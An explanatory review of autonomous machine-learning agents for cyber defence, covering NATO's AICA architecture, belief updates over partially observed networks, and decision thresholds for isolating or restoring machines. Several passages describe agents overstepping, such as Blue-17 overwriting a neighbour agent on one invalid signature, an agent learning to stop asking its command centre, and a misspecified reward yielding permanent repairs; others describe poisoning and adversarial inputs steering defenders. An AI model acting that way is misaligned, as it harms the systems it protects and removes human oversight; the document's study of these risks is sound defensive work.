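# Autonomous machine-learning agents for cyber resilience and their robustness to attack in defence

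## What is cyber resilience, and why give it to autonomous agents?

Cyber resilience is the ability of a computer system to keep doing its job during an attack, recover from it and adapt afterwards. In autonomous cyber defence, software chooses and carries out responses without a person ordering each one. Since about 2016, researchers, many of them working for armed forces, have tried to use autonomous defence to make systems more resilient. They want a program, usually called an agent, that runs on a network, vehicle or ship and detects and responds to intruders. It might cut the infected machine off from its neighbours, set up a fake server to waste the intruder's time, or wipe the machine and rebuild it from a clean copy.

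The leading approach is to let the agent learn by trial and error in a simulated network. An agent trained this way may cope with situations for which no programmer wrote a rule. Learning also gives the attacker a new target, because someone who works out what the agent has learned may be able to steer it.

### Breached but still working

In *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a December 2021 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Ron Ross and colleagues define cyber resilience, which they call "cyber resiliency", as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" attacks and other problems. They assume that a capable adversary will get through the defences and stay. They write that such an intruder can go undetected for months or years, and in the worst case forever.

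Resilience concerns what a system can still do once an intruder is inside. It differs from prevention, which uses firewalls, passwords and software patches to keep intruders out and has failed if there is a breach. In Nextgov's *NIST Updates Cyber Resiliency Guide to Account for Increasingly Sophisticated Threats* (2021), Ross compared a resilient system to a house where burglars who get through the front door find a vault or a safe in every room.

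*Approaches to Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (Kott, Blakely and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a city's traffic lights. An attacker breaks into the control network and changes the signal timing at a few intersections, using only schedules that the system accepts as valid to avoid notice. Cars still get through, but fewer of them. On the paper's account, resilience would depend on how far traffic flow drops, how long it takes to recover, and whether it settles below, at or above its old level. Two cities could fail to prevent the same break-in, yet one could be back to normal in ten minutes while the other took a day.

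Resilience improves the defender's odds a little. In *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence*, Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap repeat a common complaint in security that the defender has to counter every attack, while the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is true if a single breach is enough for the attacker to win. In a resilient system, a breach gives the attacker access to only one part, and the defender has another chance to catch them each time they try to go further.

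Cyber resilience is harder to measure than to define. In *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) found that most existing ways of assessing a system were limited as measures of its ability to absorb an attack, recover and adapt. So when someone reports that an agent has made a network more resilient, it is worth asking how they measured resilience.

Engineers build some resilience into a system through spare capacity, recent backups and barriers between parts of the network. Kott, Blakely and colleagues call this structural resilience. Active resilience is what a person or machine does during an attack. The case for autonomous agents concerns active resilience, and it begins with the observation that in most places people still do this work.

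### Watchers and doers

Alexander Kott and Paul Théron distinguish between watchers and doers. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, describes most security tools as watchers. They monitor traffic, check files, look for known signs of malware and raise an alert, then leave the rest to analysts and administrators. A doer would plan a response of several steps, weigh its risks, carry it out and repair the damage.

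Kott concedes that the line is blurred, since ordinary tools already act when they block suspicious connections and quarantine files. But he finds that they lack a planned response to a stealthy intruder who is still active, and that they barely plan for recovery. Products that link security tools together and run a prepared "playbook" when an alert arrives fall in between. Frazer-Nash, a contractor on the British research programme, reports that such rule-based playbooks are hard to scale and do not easily take account of the mission. The firm builds the alternative, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supports the general picture. It describes a field that has concentrated on detection and largely neglected systems that act without human tasking.

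One reason to use autonomous agents is that people can't always respond to an attack themselves. Kott's most frequent example is a military vehicle. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, Kott (2018) imagines one with several computers aboard, connected to its sensors and to the machinery that moves it. One of the computers is known or suspected to contain malware. In an office, local sensors would send their data to an operations centre, where analysts with good tools would find the malware and remove it remotely. The vehicle can't rely on this help because the enemy is jamming its radio or because it is keeping radio silence to hide its position. Soldiers who can reach the vehicle have neither the skill nor the time to do the analysts' job.

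That vehicle faces three separate problems. There are too few experts, and the shortage gets worse as armies and companies deploy more uncrewed machines. The link to the experts is unreliable, and an intelligent opponent will interfere with it. Kott writes that one of the first things sophisticated malware may do is degrade or spoof communications with the monitoring centre. Spoofing is arguably worse, since the centre may keep receiving reports that make the vehicle seem to be in perfect health. Finally, some attacks are too fast for any incident team. If someone takes control of a car at high speed, the response has to come within seconds or less.

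These problems support different conclusions. A shortage of experts is a reason to automate, but the automation could run in the operations centre. The defender has to be on the vehicle only because the link can break, and the need for speed is the only reason not to ask a person for permission when the link is good. A company network with a staffed security centre and reliable connections is short of experts, sometimes needs responses that fast, and rarely loses its link, so the argument for full autonomy is much weaker there than on the battlefield. Kott would also keep the operations centre. He considers a competent one more capable than any onboard agent, and asks for a clear procedure for handing control back and forth between the two. He argues from scenarios and engineering judgment, and gives no count of vehicles or networks that an agent would have saved.

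The military origin of the idea is even clearer in an earlier paper, *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019). It gives a different list of reasons: autonomous weapons, the growing complexity of the networks that will connect them, and malware that picks its own targets and finds its own way to them. The paper ties the whole project to resilience by assuming that the agents will fight malware after it gets in rather than keep it out.

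### Two workshops in October 2017

The idea took shape in IST-152, a research group of NATO's Science and Technology Organization chaired by Kott. Its main product was a general plan of the parts that a cyber-defence agent needs, which scientists from 11 countries worked on between September 2016 and September 2019. In October 2017 the group held a workshop on autonomous agents in Prague. Another NATO workshop, IST-153, met in Munich the following week to discuss cyber resilience. Kott co-chaired both workshops, and both reports came out in April 2018. Despite these links, the Munich participants wanted surprisingly little from agents.

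Kott and colleagues gave machine learning two modest jobs, both in monitoring. The first was to help with large and changing networks. Detection systems often could not keep up with the number of devices on a large network, and every change to the network could mean redoing the security analysis from scratch. Kott and colleagues hoped that learning algorithms, together with methods that analyse a system piece by piece, would ease both difficulties. The second job was to forecast which device an attacker will target, when, and how often each kind of intrusion will occur.

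The Munich report has no chapter on autonomous agents, and it does not reconcile two statements in its sections about the role of humans. In one section, Benjamin Blakely and three co-authors expected human intervention to supply most of the active resilience. In another, Igor Linkov, Kott and others pointed out that automated processes can develop an attack in seconds, so responses can "no longer rely only on human judgment".

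The Munich group named a set of defensive moves that agents would later take over. Cyber deception means misleading the intruder and recording what they do. Moving target defence means changing the system's layout, such as its addresses or its software, so that what the intruder has learned about it is no longer correct. Clone defence means restoring the system to the last state its owners know to be good. The group also proposed a sensible way to test such tools, which is to have a team of friendly attackers target the system first without the tools and then with them, and to measure the average time to recovery in each case.

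The Prague workshop's report, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), went much further, calling for partly autonomous agents that "actively patrol the friendly network" and react far faster than a person could. It acknowledged that vehicles and missiles, where the argument for an agent is strongest, offer little electrical power, little computing capacity and only an intermittent connection. Training data were also scarce. Armed forces restrict access to records from real operations, the records seldom have labels that mark which events were hostile, and attackers keep changing their methods, so older labels may mislead.

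In the Prague report's section on machine learning, Nandi Leslie and three co-authors warned that an agent that learns has to defend its own learning, both during training, when an attacker may corrupt the data, and in use, when an attacker may feed it inputs designed to deceive it. They gave this warning while such agents were still rudimentary. In 2019 Théron and Kott reported the IST-152 group's view that daily military use was at least 10 to 15 years away, which would mean 2029 at the earliest.

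### How a defender learns

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples or experience instead of from rules written by a programmer. The program is usually a neural network, a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the output is useful. The most familiar method uses labelled examples. A neural network trained on a million connections between computers, each labelled "harmless" or "hostile", learns to label new ones. This method works for systems that detect attacks but suits agents that respond to them less well, partly because labels are scarce and partly because a label does not show what to do. Knowing that a server is infected does not settle whether to disconnect it now or in an hour, when the people who depend on it have finished.

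Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, perhaps a list of machines with the latest alerts for each. It then picks an action, such as inspecting a machine, isolating it, restoring it, setting up a decoy, or doing nothing. Finally, it receives a reward, a number that reflects how good the situation is. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation, and in most modern agents the policy is a neural network. Early in training the policy is little better than choosing at random. Over many thousands of steps, the training procedure makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely and the others less likely.

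People choose the rewards, and their choice strongly affects what the agent learns to do. In a typical set-up, the agent loses points for every machine the intruder controls and for every ordinary user who cannot work. Its score is the total over a test run, so if all the rewards are penalties, the best possible score is zero. If the designers forget to penalise lost working time, the agent may well learn to protect the network by keeping every machine permanently under repair.

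The agent sees alerts rather than the true state of the network. Some alerts are false, and a careful intruder sets off few. Researchers call this kind of problem, in which an agent must act step by step on incomplete information, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

Learning by trial and error on a live network could disrupt the people who rely on it, so researchers train agents in a simulator, a program that imitates the network, its users and its intruders and can run the same attack repeatedly. Using colours borrowed from military exercises, they call the defender the blue agent, the attacker the red agent and the simulated ordinary users green agents. Green agents produce harmless traffic in which the red agent can hide, cause false alarms, and lose service when the blue agent cuts something off. The red agent may follow a fixed script or learn too. Either way, the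 blue agent learns to beat the opponents it has practised against on the network it has practised on, and its performance may drop on a real network, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap.

CSET and the Alan Turing Institute judged in June 2023 that reinforcement learning was the leading approach to cyber-defence agents. They traced the interest to the programs that DeepMind built to play Go and chess between 2015 and 2018, and to OpenAI's release of the "gym", a common format for simulators that made such experiments much easier to run. Gyms for cyber defence followed, and then an open competition called CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation). Success in games may not carry over to cyber defence, because a chess program sees the whole board and the rules never change. The cyber agents of 2023 also worked with fewer variables than the game-playing programs had, and CSET called their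 abilities rudimentary.

Hicks, Bates and colleagues go further in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. They consider reinforcement learning uniquely suited to the task because it learns from interaction and does not depend on human assumptions, which adversaries routinely exploit. This argument has some merit, since an attacker who knows that administrators never suspect the backup server will target it. But a trained policy also has regular patterns of behaviour, learned in the simulator, that its owners may not know about and an attacker can look for.

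An attacker can exploit such a habit with an adversarial perturbation, a small, deliberate change to a model's input that makes the model choose wrongly. Suppose a policy treats a certain pattern of connections as harmless because only green agents produced it in training. An intruder who alters their traffic to resemble that pattern may go unnoticed, even though a human analyst would see hardly any difference between the original and altered traffic. In poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, corrupting what the model learns from so that it behaves badly later. An adaptive attacker studies a particular defender and changes tactics to beat it. Adversarial robustness is how well the model keeps working under such attacks.

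### When the defender does the damage

An agent that can act on a system may, by mistake, take down the system it is there to protect, whereas a tool that only monitors would miss an intruder or raise a false alarm. Kott calls the agent "a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw". It may crash the computer it defends, disable software that the mission needs or delete important data. This is an old problem in resilience engineering. *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* (2018) notes that any measure meant to raise resilience can have unforeseen effects that lower it.

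Learned behaviour can disrupt a network even without an attacker. Kott, Thomas and colleagues describe a network whose gateways have each learned to slow down when a single source suddenly sends a lot of traffic. This is a reasonable response for one gateway, but if all of them have learned it, a surge of messages during an emergency will slow the whole network when people need it most.

Kott weighs the harm an agent might do against the harm of doing nothing, and in an interview for AFCEA's *Army Gears Up To Battle for Cyber Resilience* he added that human defenders break things as well. Both points are fair, but they treat the agent's mistakes as accidents whose low probability can be weighed against the benefits. An opponent who can cause the mistakes on purpose changes that calculation. In the example of the vehicle with its radio jammed, if the intruder can make the computer that controls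 the brakes look infected, the agent may isolate it, which would disable the brakes without the intruder having to break into them.

An agent can also choose the right action too late. If it isolates a computer after the malware has moved to another, the vehicle loses the use of that computer and still has the malware on board. Restoring a computer also takes time, during which nobody can use it. The obvious way to guard against deception is to wait for more evidence before acting, but during an attack that delay may lead to the loss of the vehicle.

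## How does an agent detect an attack and choose a response?

The IST-152 group's general plan for a cyber-defence agent, the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) reference architecture, gives the agent five functions. The agent senses its surroundings and works out what state they are in, plans and selects a response, consults other agents or people, carries out the response, and learns from the result. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) derives this scheme from a standard textbook on artificial intelligence. It describes what each part should receive and pass on, but mostly leaves open how to build it.

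Kott and colleagues' main example is an attack on a military vehicle. During routine maintenance, a technician plugs in equipment that carries malware. The malware copies itself to the vehicle management system, the computer that drives the vehicle. From there it tries to reach the battle management system, a mission computer that holds orders, maps and status reports, and then the computer that runs the radios. The radios are saved in one version of the example and lost in another.

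### What the agent sees

While the maintenance equipment is connected, an agent on the driving computer logs file transfers and configuration changes. Both are normal during maintenance, so neither looks suspicious. After the equipment is disconnected, the malware begins to probe the vehicle's network for the mission computer. The agent compares this traffic with a model of normal behaviour and finds a mismatch. This comparison should be easier on an army vehicle than in an office, because most army systems have precisely defined operating limits.

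The agent now marks both computers as suspect. It soon finds an unauthorised change to a file on the mission computer and rates that computer as more suspect. Then the malware connects to the radio computer, and the agent marks that as suspect too. In the version that ends badly, the malware takes over the radios without the sensors registering anything, so the agent's estimate for the radios does not change. The agent does not conclude that the driving computer is very probably infected until the vehicle starts to respond strangely.

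### How much an alert is worth

A detector that rarely flags clean machines can still produce mostly false alerts if clean machines far outnumber compromised ones. Suppose 100 of a network's 20,000 machines are compromised, and the detector flags 90% of compromised machines and 2% of clean ones. It will flag 90 compromised machines and 398 of the 19,900 clean ones, so a flagged machine has only about an 18% chance of being compromised.

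Suppose a second detector with the same error rates checks those 488 machines. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it raises an alert on 81 of the 90 compromised machines and on about 8 of the 398 clean ones. A machine with two alerts has about a 91% chance of being compromised. If the second detector raises no alert, the chance falls to about 2%. Each independent alert multiplies the odds of compromise by 45, the ratio of 90% to 2%, so two alerts raise the odds from 1:199 to 45:199 and then to 2,025:199.

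Real alerts are rarely independent. A legitimate but unusual software update may change a system file, open a new connection and keep the processor busy, setting off three detectors at once. Two detectors may also read the same log or have been trained on the same examples of attacks. Suppose the second detector still catches 90% of the compromised machines but repeats half of the first one's false alarms. Then 81 compromised machines and 199 clean ones set off both detectors, so two alerts mean a 29% chance of compromise. An agent that treated alerts as independent would multiply the odds by 45 for each one, and after three alerts about one software update it would put the chance of an intrusion at 99.8%.

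Kott and colleagues want the sensing function to combine related data and remove duplicates before passing anything on. This removes repeated copies of a record, but different records can still have the same cause. On the vehicle, the probing and the connection that follows it may both come from a faulty diagnostic tool. The changed file is better evidence of an attack, because such a tool would be unlikely to alter it. Agreement between sensors is also weaker evidence if an attacker can plant false signs in several of them.

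### Acting on a belief

The calculation above covers one machine at one moment. An agent has to judge a whole network while the attacker moves through it and the agent's own responses change it. Researchers usually write this problem as a POMDP, the model for acting step by step on incomplete information. Hicks and colleagues define it by seven parts, (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ). *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) specifies each part for a small industrial network in which three computers supervise the controllers of two water tanks.

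| Part | On a real network | In the water-tank network |
|---|---|---|
| S, the states | Which machines the intruder controls, and what every machine is running | How far the attacker has got on each computer, whether each tank works normally, and the attacker's last move: 7,500 combinations |
| A, the actions | Inspect, isolate, restore, set up a decoy, wait | Wait, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything |
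| P, the transitions: the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | How intruders advance, what users do, and what a response changes | An attempt to break in may succeed or fail; a reset removes the attacker |
| R, the rewards | Penalties for damage and for disrupting users | Per step, minus 10 for a corrupted tank and up to minus 3.5 for a computer; minus 2 to reset a computer and minus 3 to reset a tank |
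| Ω, the observations | Logs, alerts and traffic records | Counts of data packets passing between parts of the network |
| O, the observation model: the probability of each observation, given the state and the action | How often sensors miss attacks or raise false alarms | Estimated from 40,000 half-minute periods of measured traffic |
| γ, the discount factor, from 0 to 1 | How much a later loss counts compared with a loss now | 1, so later losses count in full |

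The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and r₂ the one after it. With a γ of 0.9, a loss ten steps away counts only about 35% as much as one now, so a low γ can make an agent neglect a patient intruder. The model also divides time into steps, but Hicks and colleagues point out that real scans and repairs take from seconds to many minutes, and that attackers do not take turns with the defender.

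Because the agent cannot see the state, it cannot follow a rule such as "isolate the radios if malware controls them". On the vehicle, its readings were the same just before and just after the radios fell. What it can do is give each possible state a probability and choose the action with the best expected result across all of them. This set of probabilities is its belief, b. After taking action a and observing o, the agent computes a new belief for every state s′:

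b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum covers all the states the network might have been in and gives the predicted probability that the network is now in s′. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states that would often produce the latest observation, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The two-alert calculation applies the same formula to a machine that does not change between alerts.

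A belief also preserves old evidence. An agent that reacts only to its latest readings loses the evidence of probing as soon as the probing stops. Le and Stadler trained some policies on the latest packet counts alone, others on the last four sets of counts, and others on a belief. The policies that used a belief did best against all three simulated attackers. Policies given four sets of counts tended to do no better than those given one, so more raw history is not a reliable substitute for a belief.

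Exact belief updates are difficult because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of machines and other components, and the computation grows with the square of the number of states. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, counted about 10³⁹ states in the second CAGE competition's network of 11 machines. They instead used a particle filter, which keeps a limited set of guesses about the true state. The program picks a guess at random, simulates one step from it, and keeps the result if the simulated observation matches the real one. It repeats this until it has a full new set. If 300 of 500 guesses in the new set have an intruder on the mail server, the agent's belief in that intrusion is 60%. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) and *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions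 in IT Systems* (2025) use the same method, and both note that the estimate approaches the exact belief as the number of guesses grows.

More guesses cannot correct a wrong model, though. For the water tanks, Le and Stadler would have needed about 100 million measurements to estimate the observation model for every combination of state and action. They had 40,000, which took 14 days of attacks on a working copy of the network to collect, so they assumed that the traffic depends only on what the attacker is doing. For CAGE-2 they could find the transition probabilities in the simulator's source code, but a real network has no equivalent.

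Some simulators remove the problem of detection by giving the agent information it would not have on a real network. The experts whom Hicks and colleagues consulted complained of these "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised machines taken straight from the simulator's records. An agent trained on them gets no practice in judging whether an alert is real.

### Looking has a price

Kott and colleagues note that an agent generally has to do something to observe anything, even if it only reads a file. Sensing is therefore one of the actions the agent must choose between. In CAGE-2, the action "analyse" checks one machine for signs of an intruder. It carries no points penalty and leaves the intruder's access unchanged, but it uses the defender's turn, and the attacker makes a move in the meantime.

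An agent on the vehicle may reveal itself when it inspects the system, because it must ask the operating system to read memory or files, and malware may intercept those requests. Kott and colleagues therefore propose that a stealthy agent sense only on demand, and they concede that such an agent may cut itself off from outside orders. In *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019) propose placing the agent on the same device but outside the operating system it protects, so that malware could neither see it nor feed it false information. This would reduce the risk of exposure, but each check would still take time and computing power.

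Another check is worthwhile only if its result could change the agent's response. If a machine has an 18% chance of being compromised, a second independent detector would raise that to 91% with an alert or lower it to 2% without one, which may well settle whether to restore the machine. At 99%, another check mainly gives the intruder more time. The probability at which the agent should stop checking and respond depends on how much harm a wrong response would do.

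### Scripts, plans and learned policies

The second AICA function turns the agent's picture of the situation into a response. A planner lists the actions that are possible in the current state and predicts the states that each could lead to, then does the same for those states. Kott and colleagues imagine the vehicle in combat, with a changed system file and a radio transmission that the agent has never seen before. The options are to do nothing, shut down one radio, or shut down the whole computer system. The planner may predict that shutting down the radio will make a weapon malfunction, a consequence that someone looking only at the radio would miss. With ten actions and three possible outcomes for each, planning five steps ahead produces about 24 million branches, so the planner has to discard most of them early.

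A separate selector compares the predicted states with the mission's goals, such as protecting the crew or completing the task. In combat it takes one of the first plans available, perhaps restoring the changed file from a backup. If the vehicle is parked at its base and the attack looks harmless, the selector can wait for more plans and prioritise identifying the attacker. It may then choose to plant a fake password file, and more if something opens the first. The choices differ because the agent has different amounts of time and different things to lose in each situation.

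An agent can choose a response in three broad ways, by following a script, planning or using a learned policy. A script, the simplest of these, is a set of rules that link conditions to actions. Scripts are fast and a person can check them, and Kott would fall back on them when there is no time to plan. However, they cover only situations their writers foresaw, and experts must keep rewriting them as the network changes. A planner can handle new combinations of circumstances and show which predicted consequence led to its choice, but it needs time and a good model of cause and effect. A learned policy does most of its computing during training, so a neural network can then turn each belief into an action almost at once. But it does so without an explanation, and the policy may not suit a different computer network. Language models are a newer way to generate responses.

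The water-tank study directly compares a learned policy with a reasonable script. The script used the belief to calculate the expected penalty for leaving each computer or tank alone for one step, and reset the worst one if that penalty exceeded a threshold based on the penalty for a reset. The learned policy, which also used the belief, had lower total penalties against all three attackers in simulation. This is probably because the script counted only the current step, while the policy had learned to account for what a break-in leads to. A computer that the attacker has broken into adds a penalty of 1.5 per step and a reset adds 2, so the script would tend to wait until the attacker had probably also learned how to control the tanks from it, which adds 3.5. Le and Stadler also found that the policy performed nearly as well as one that could see the true state, both in simulation and on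 the working copy of the network. However, they tested it on the kinds of attacker it had trained against, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform against a new kind.

Kott and colleagues are not entirely consistent about which method they prefer. They consider it "extremely unlikely" that anyone can build a sufficiently complete model of how a computer responds to actions, so they favour methods that learn directly which actions work. Yet their planner depends on predicting the effects of actions. They suggest that a neural network could make these predictions, but training it would require examples of what each action does in each situation, which are as hard to get as a complete model. Combining the methods seems most practical. A learned policy could propose a few promising actions, a planner could check those for side effects, and a script could take over in an emergency.

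### Asking for help

An agent's third function is to consult other agents, which it may do before it acts. This protects the radios in the better version of the vehicle story, where each computer has its own agent. The agent on the driving computer detects the probing and warns the others. When the malware reaches the radio computer, the agent there is already refusing any configuration change that lacks special privileges, so the malware cannot take over the radio channel.

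An agent that asks for advice may wait a long time for an answer or never get one. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott describe a 28-second scenario, with timings invented to show the order of events. An agent called Blue-17 detects suspicious activity on its device after a fraction of a second and requests advice from its command centre. At 3 seconds it has received no answer, so it queries two neighbouring agents. At 10 seconds it stops waiting, and at 12 it acts alone. It has spent almost all of those 12 seconds waiting, which left the malware free to work.

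At 23 seconds, Blue-17 receives a reply with an invalid signature from a neighbour, Blue-23. Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 is compromised, quarantines it and overwrites it with a fresh copy of itself. This is a drastic response to a single alert, although the paper presents it as a success. A damaged message, a fault in the neighbour's clock or an attacker trying to make the agents attack each other might also produce an invalid signature.

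Designers must also decide how many agents to use. In a centralised design, a master agent collects all the evidence and makes the decisions, while simple client programs on the other computers send it data and carry out its commands. The master can combine the probing of the network and the changed file into one belief. But if the malware disables the master or cuts it off, the clients may be helpless unless some are full copies that can take over. A neural network that takes in the whole computer network as one list of numbers also has trouble when someone adds a machine and the list gets longer. Hicks and colleagues suggest describing each machine separately and using a type of neural network that can handle any number of machines.

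In a distributed design, every computer has a capable agent, and the agents negotiate as equals. An agent that loses contact with the others can still protect its own part of the vehicle. But the agents must maintain a consistent view of the situation and agree on who does what. Kott and colleagues give the example of an agent that warns a neighbour about a malicious service running on both their machines. The neighbour may stop the service at once, finish its current plan first, ask for help with another task in exchange, or ignore the warning.

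The messages can also reveal the agents to the malware. They also bring back the problem of alerts that are not independent, because an agent that receives the same warning by two routes may count it as two pieces of evidence. Kott and colleagues do not recommend either design, and say that the choice depends on the system's layout, computing power and level of secrecy, and on the cost. A master with full copies in reserve looks sensible for a single vehicle with reliable internal wiring. In a group of vehicles that often lose radio contact, each vehicle needs an agent that can manage alone.

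### Carrying it out

The fourth function requires system administrator privileges. In the parked vehicle, the agents isolate their computers from the shared wiring and start automatic diagnosis and recovery. The maintenance crew then finds the malware and learns from the logs how it got in. The order is therefore to detect, warn, isolate, examine and recover. Isolation comes before recovery because a clean computer still connected to an infected one may soon be reinfected. Cutting off all three computers does little harm in a parked vehicle but could be disastrous in a moving one.

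An agent can use deception during isolation, or between isolation and recovery. Blue-17 is not sure that it has found malware, so it first confines the suspect program and its communications to a honeypot, a decoy system where it can watch the program. This limits the damage while the agent gathers evidence, and is easier to undo than deleting the program. In another of Kott and colleagues' scenarios, agents near a compromised device set up fake services likely to interest the attacker. While the attacker explores these, the agents check their own files for infection and share what they find, aiming to restore the compromised device.

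Each action should either finish completely or change nothing, so that a failure does not leave a computer half repaired. The agent then checks first that the action took place and then that it had the intended effect. In an example from Kott and colleagues, an agent finds an unexpected file, deletes it and confirms that it is gone, but then observes traffic to the enemy's control server. The intrusion has continued despite the deletion, so the agent has to revise its plan.

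### Learning from the result

The fifth function uses such experiences to improve later choices. The agent can store each one as an episode, a sequence of actions and observations with a score for the outcome. In the simplest version, if the agent's last two actions match the start of an episode that ended well, it takes the remaining actions in that episode. A more powerful version trains a neural network on the episodes to predict the value of every possible next action, and the agent takes the one with the highest predicted value. This is a form of reinforcement learning. It needs far more experience than a vehicle is likely to collect from real attacks, so most of that experience would have to come from exercises and simulations.

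Kott and colleagues leave open how much an agent should learn during a mission. It could learn nothing until it returns, record what it sees without changing its behaviour, or adapt as it goes. Adapting would help against malware that changes its methods, but it could also let an attacker influence what the agent learns. It also makes testing harder, because the agent changes after its owners have approved it. Kott and colleagues say that new ways to certify such agents are needed.

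An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from accurate experience. Blue-17 asked its command centre for instructions, waited and got no reply. After enough missions under radio jamming, an agent that learns from rewards might well learn that asking wastes time and stop doing it, even when the radio works. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott say the agent must not be allowed to learn this.

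## When should an agent isolate or restore a machine?

An agent that detects signs of an intruder on a machine can isolate the machine, restore it, or keep monitoring it. Isolation stops the intruder from using the machine to reach other machines, but leaves them in control of it. Restoring the machine removes them, but nobody can use it in the meantime, and the intruder may return through the same weakness. Either action can do more harm than the intruder would have done, so the agent has to compare the likely harm from acting with the likely harm from waiting.

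### What each action does

Sometimes an agent only needs to block one route, lock one account or stop one program, rather than disconnect the whole machine.

| Action | What it does | What it leaves undone | What it costs the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | A firewall drops messages from one address, or between two | The intruder still controls the machine and may find another route | Any legitimate traffic on that route |
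| Disconnect or segment | Shuts the machine's network port, or confines it to a closed part of the network | Malware keeps running on the machine | Everyone who needs the machine loses it |
| Suspend an account | Stops a stolen password from opening new sessions | Open sessions and other stolen accounts may still work | The account's owner cannot work |
| Kill a process | Ends a malicious program while the machine stays online | A hidden copy may start again | Little, if the agent chose the right process |
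| Restore | Replaces the machine's software with a clean image | The original weakness remains unless someone fixes it | The machine is out of use, and recent data may be lost |

A thorough restoration changes more than the software. In Le and Stadler's water-tank study, each reset reboots the component, renews its login details and changes its network address, so the attacker can no longer use the stolen password or the old address. But after the agent resets a tank's controller, the supervisory computers cannot reach it until they receive the new address. The model assumes that every action takes effect immediately, and it does not yet include safety constraints, such as a rule against resetting a controller while its tank is filling. Le and Stadler note that guidelines for industrial systems leave such responses largely to human operators.

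Spare machines make restoration less disruptive. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) studies a service that runs on several copies, called replicas, which agree on each answer so that a few compromised ones cannot corrupt it. The service needs at least 2f + 1 + k replicas to withstand f failures while it restores k others, so it needs at least four to handle one failure and one restoration at a time. If k replicas are already being restored, the next one has to wait, no matter how suspicious it looks.

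### A threshold for acting

Let p be the chance that a machine is compromised, C the cost of isolating a healthy machine, and L the net loss avoided by isolating a compromised one. Isolation wastes C with probability 1 − p and saves L with probability p. It is worthwhile on average when

pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + L).

Suppose isolating a healthy laptop does 1 unit of harm and isolating a compromised one prevents 9. The threshold for isolation is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Mistakenly isolating a server that many people rely on might do 10 units of harm. If isolating it when compromised still prevents 9, the threshold rises to 10/19, or about 53%. After one alert from the detector in the earlier example, the chance of compromise is 18%, which justifies isolating the laptop but not the server. After two independent alerts, the chance is 91%, which justifies isolating either.

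An intruder on a busy server can usually do more damage than one on a laptop, so L tends to rise with C. If both are ten times as high for the server as for the laptop, the threshold is still 10%, so an agent should not always be slower to isolate important machines. High thresholds suit machines that the mission needs but an intruder can do little with, such as the only label printer in a warehouse. The same rule applies to restoring a machine, with different values for C and L.

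### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares acting now with not acting, but an agent can often check again first. With an 18% chance of compromise, isolating the laptop at once wastes 0.82 units on average. If the agent first consults a second, independent detector and isolates only after another alert, the average loss from wrong decisions falls to 0.18 units. The check is worthwhile unless the delay would let an intruder do more than about 3.4 units of damage, over a third of what isolation would save. Against malware that spreads within seconds, the agent may have to act on the first alert.

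C and L are also estimates. If C is 1, the threshold is 20% when L is 4 and 5% when L is 19, so a machine with an 18% chance of compromise would stay connected under the first estimate but not the second. Sometimes this uncertainty does not matter. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) works out when a system can wait for signs of attack before recovering and when it should recover proactively. For some combinations of probabilities, the system's designers can rule out a policy whatever the costs.

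The simple rule also leaves out the spread of intrusions, which raises L. *CSLE* (2026), a paper on a platform for training security agents, includes a model in which a needless recovery causes a loss of 1 and each step of an unrecovered intrusion causes a loss of 2. The simple rule would put the threshold at 33%. But each compromised machine also adds 20 percentage points to the chance that each of its neighbours will be compromised in the next step. With three healthy neighbours, this adds 0.6 intrusions on average. If those intrusions go unrecovered for one step, they add 1.2 to L, and the threshold drops to 24%. An agent should therefore recover a machine with many healthy neighbours on weaker evidence than one with few.

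### Looking several steps ahead

Taking later steps into account changes the threshold but does not always remove it. Hammar and Stadler proved that, in their model, the best strategy is to restore a replica once the belief that it is compromised passes a threshold. For the proof, they assume that replicas fail independently, and they justify this by placing the replicas in different locations and running different software on them.

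Hammar and Li (2026), in *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout*, do not assume that replicas fail independently. On their test system, replicas that run the same software version are open to the same attacks, so one failure makes others more likely. They set a penalty of 1 for a needless restoration and 0.2 for every step in which a failed replica goes unrestored. Over a single step, and ignoring the penalty for losing the whole service, comparing the expected penalties of restoring and waiting gives a threshold of 83% probability that the replica has failed. This is close to the fixed 90% rule that Hammar and Li used for comparison. Both thresholds are probably too high, because a failed replica keeps adding penalties and endangers the others.

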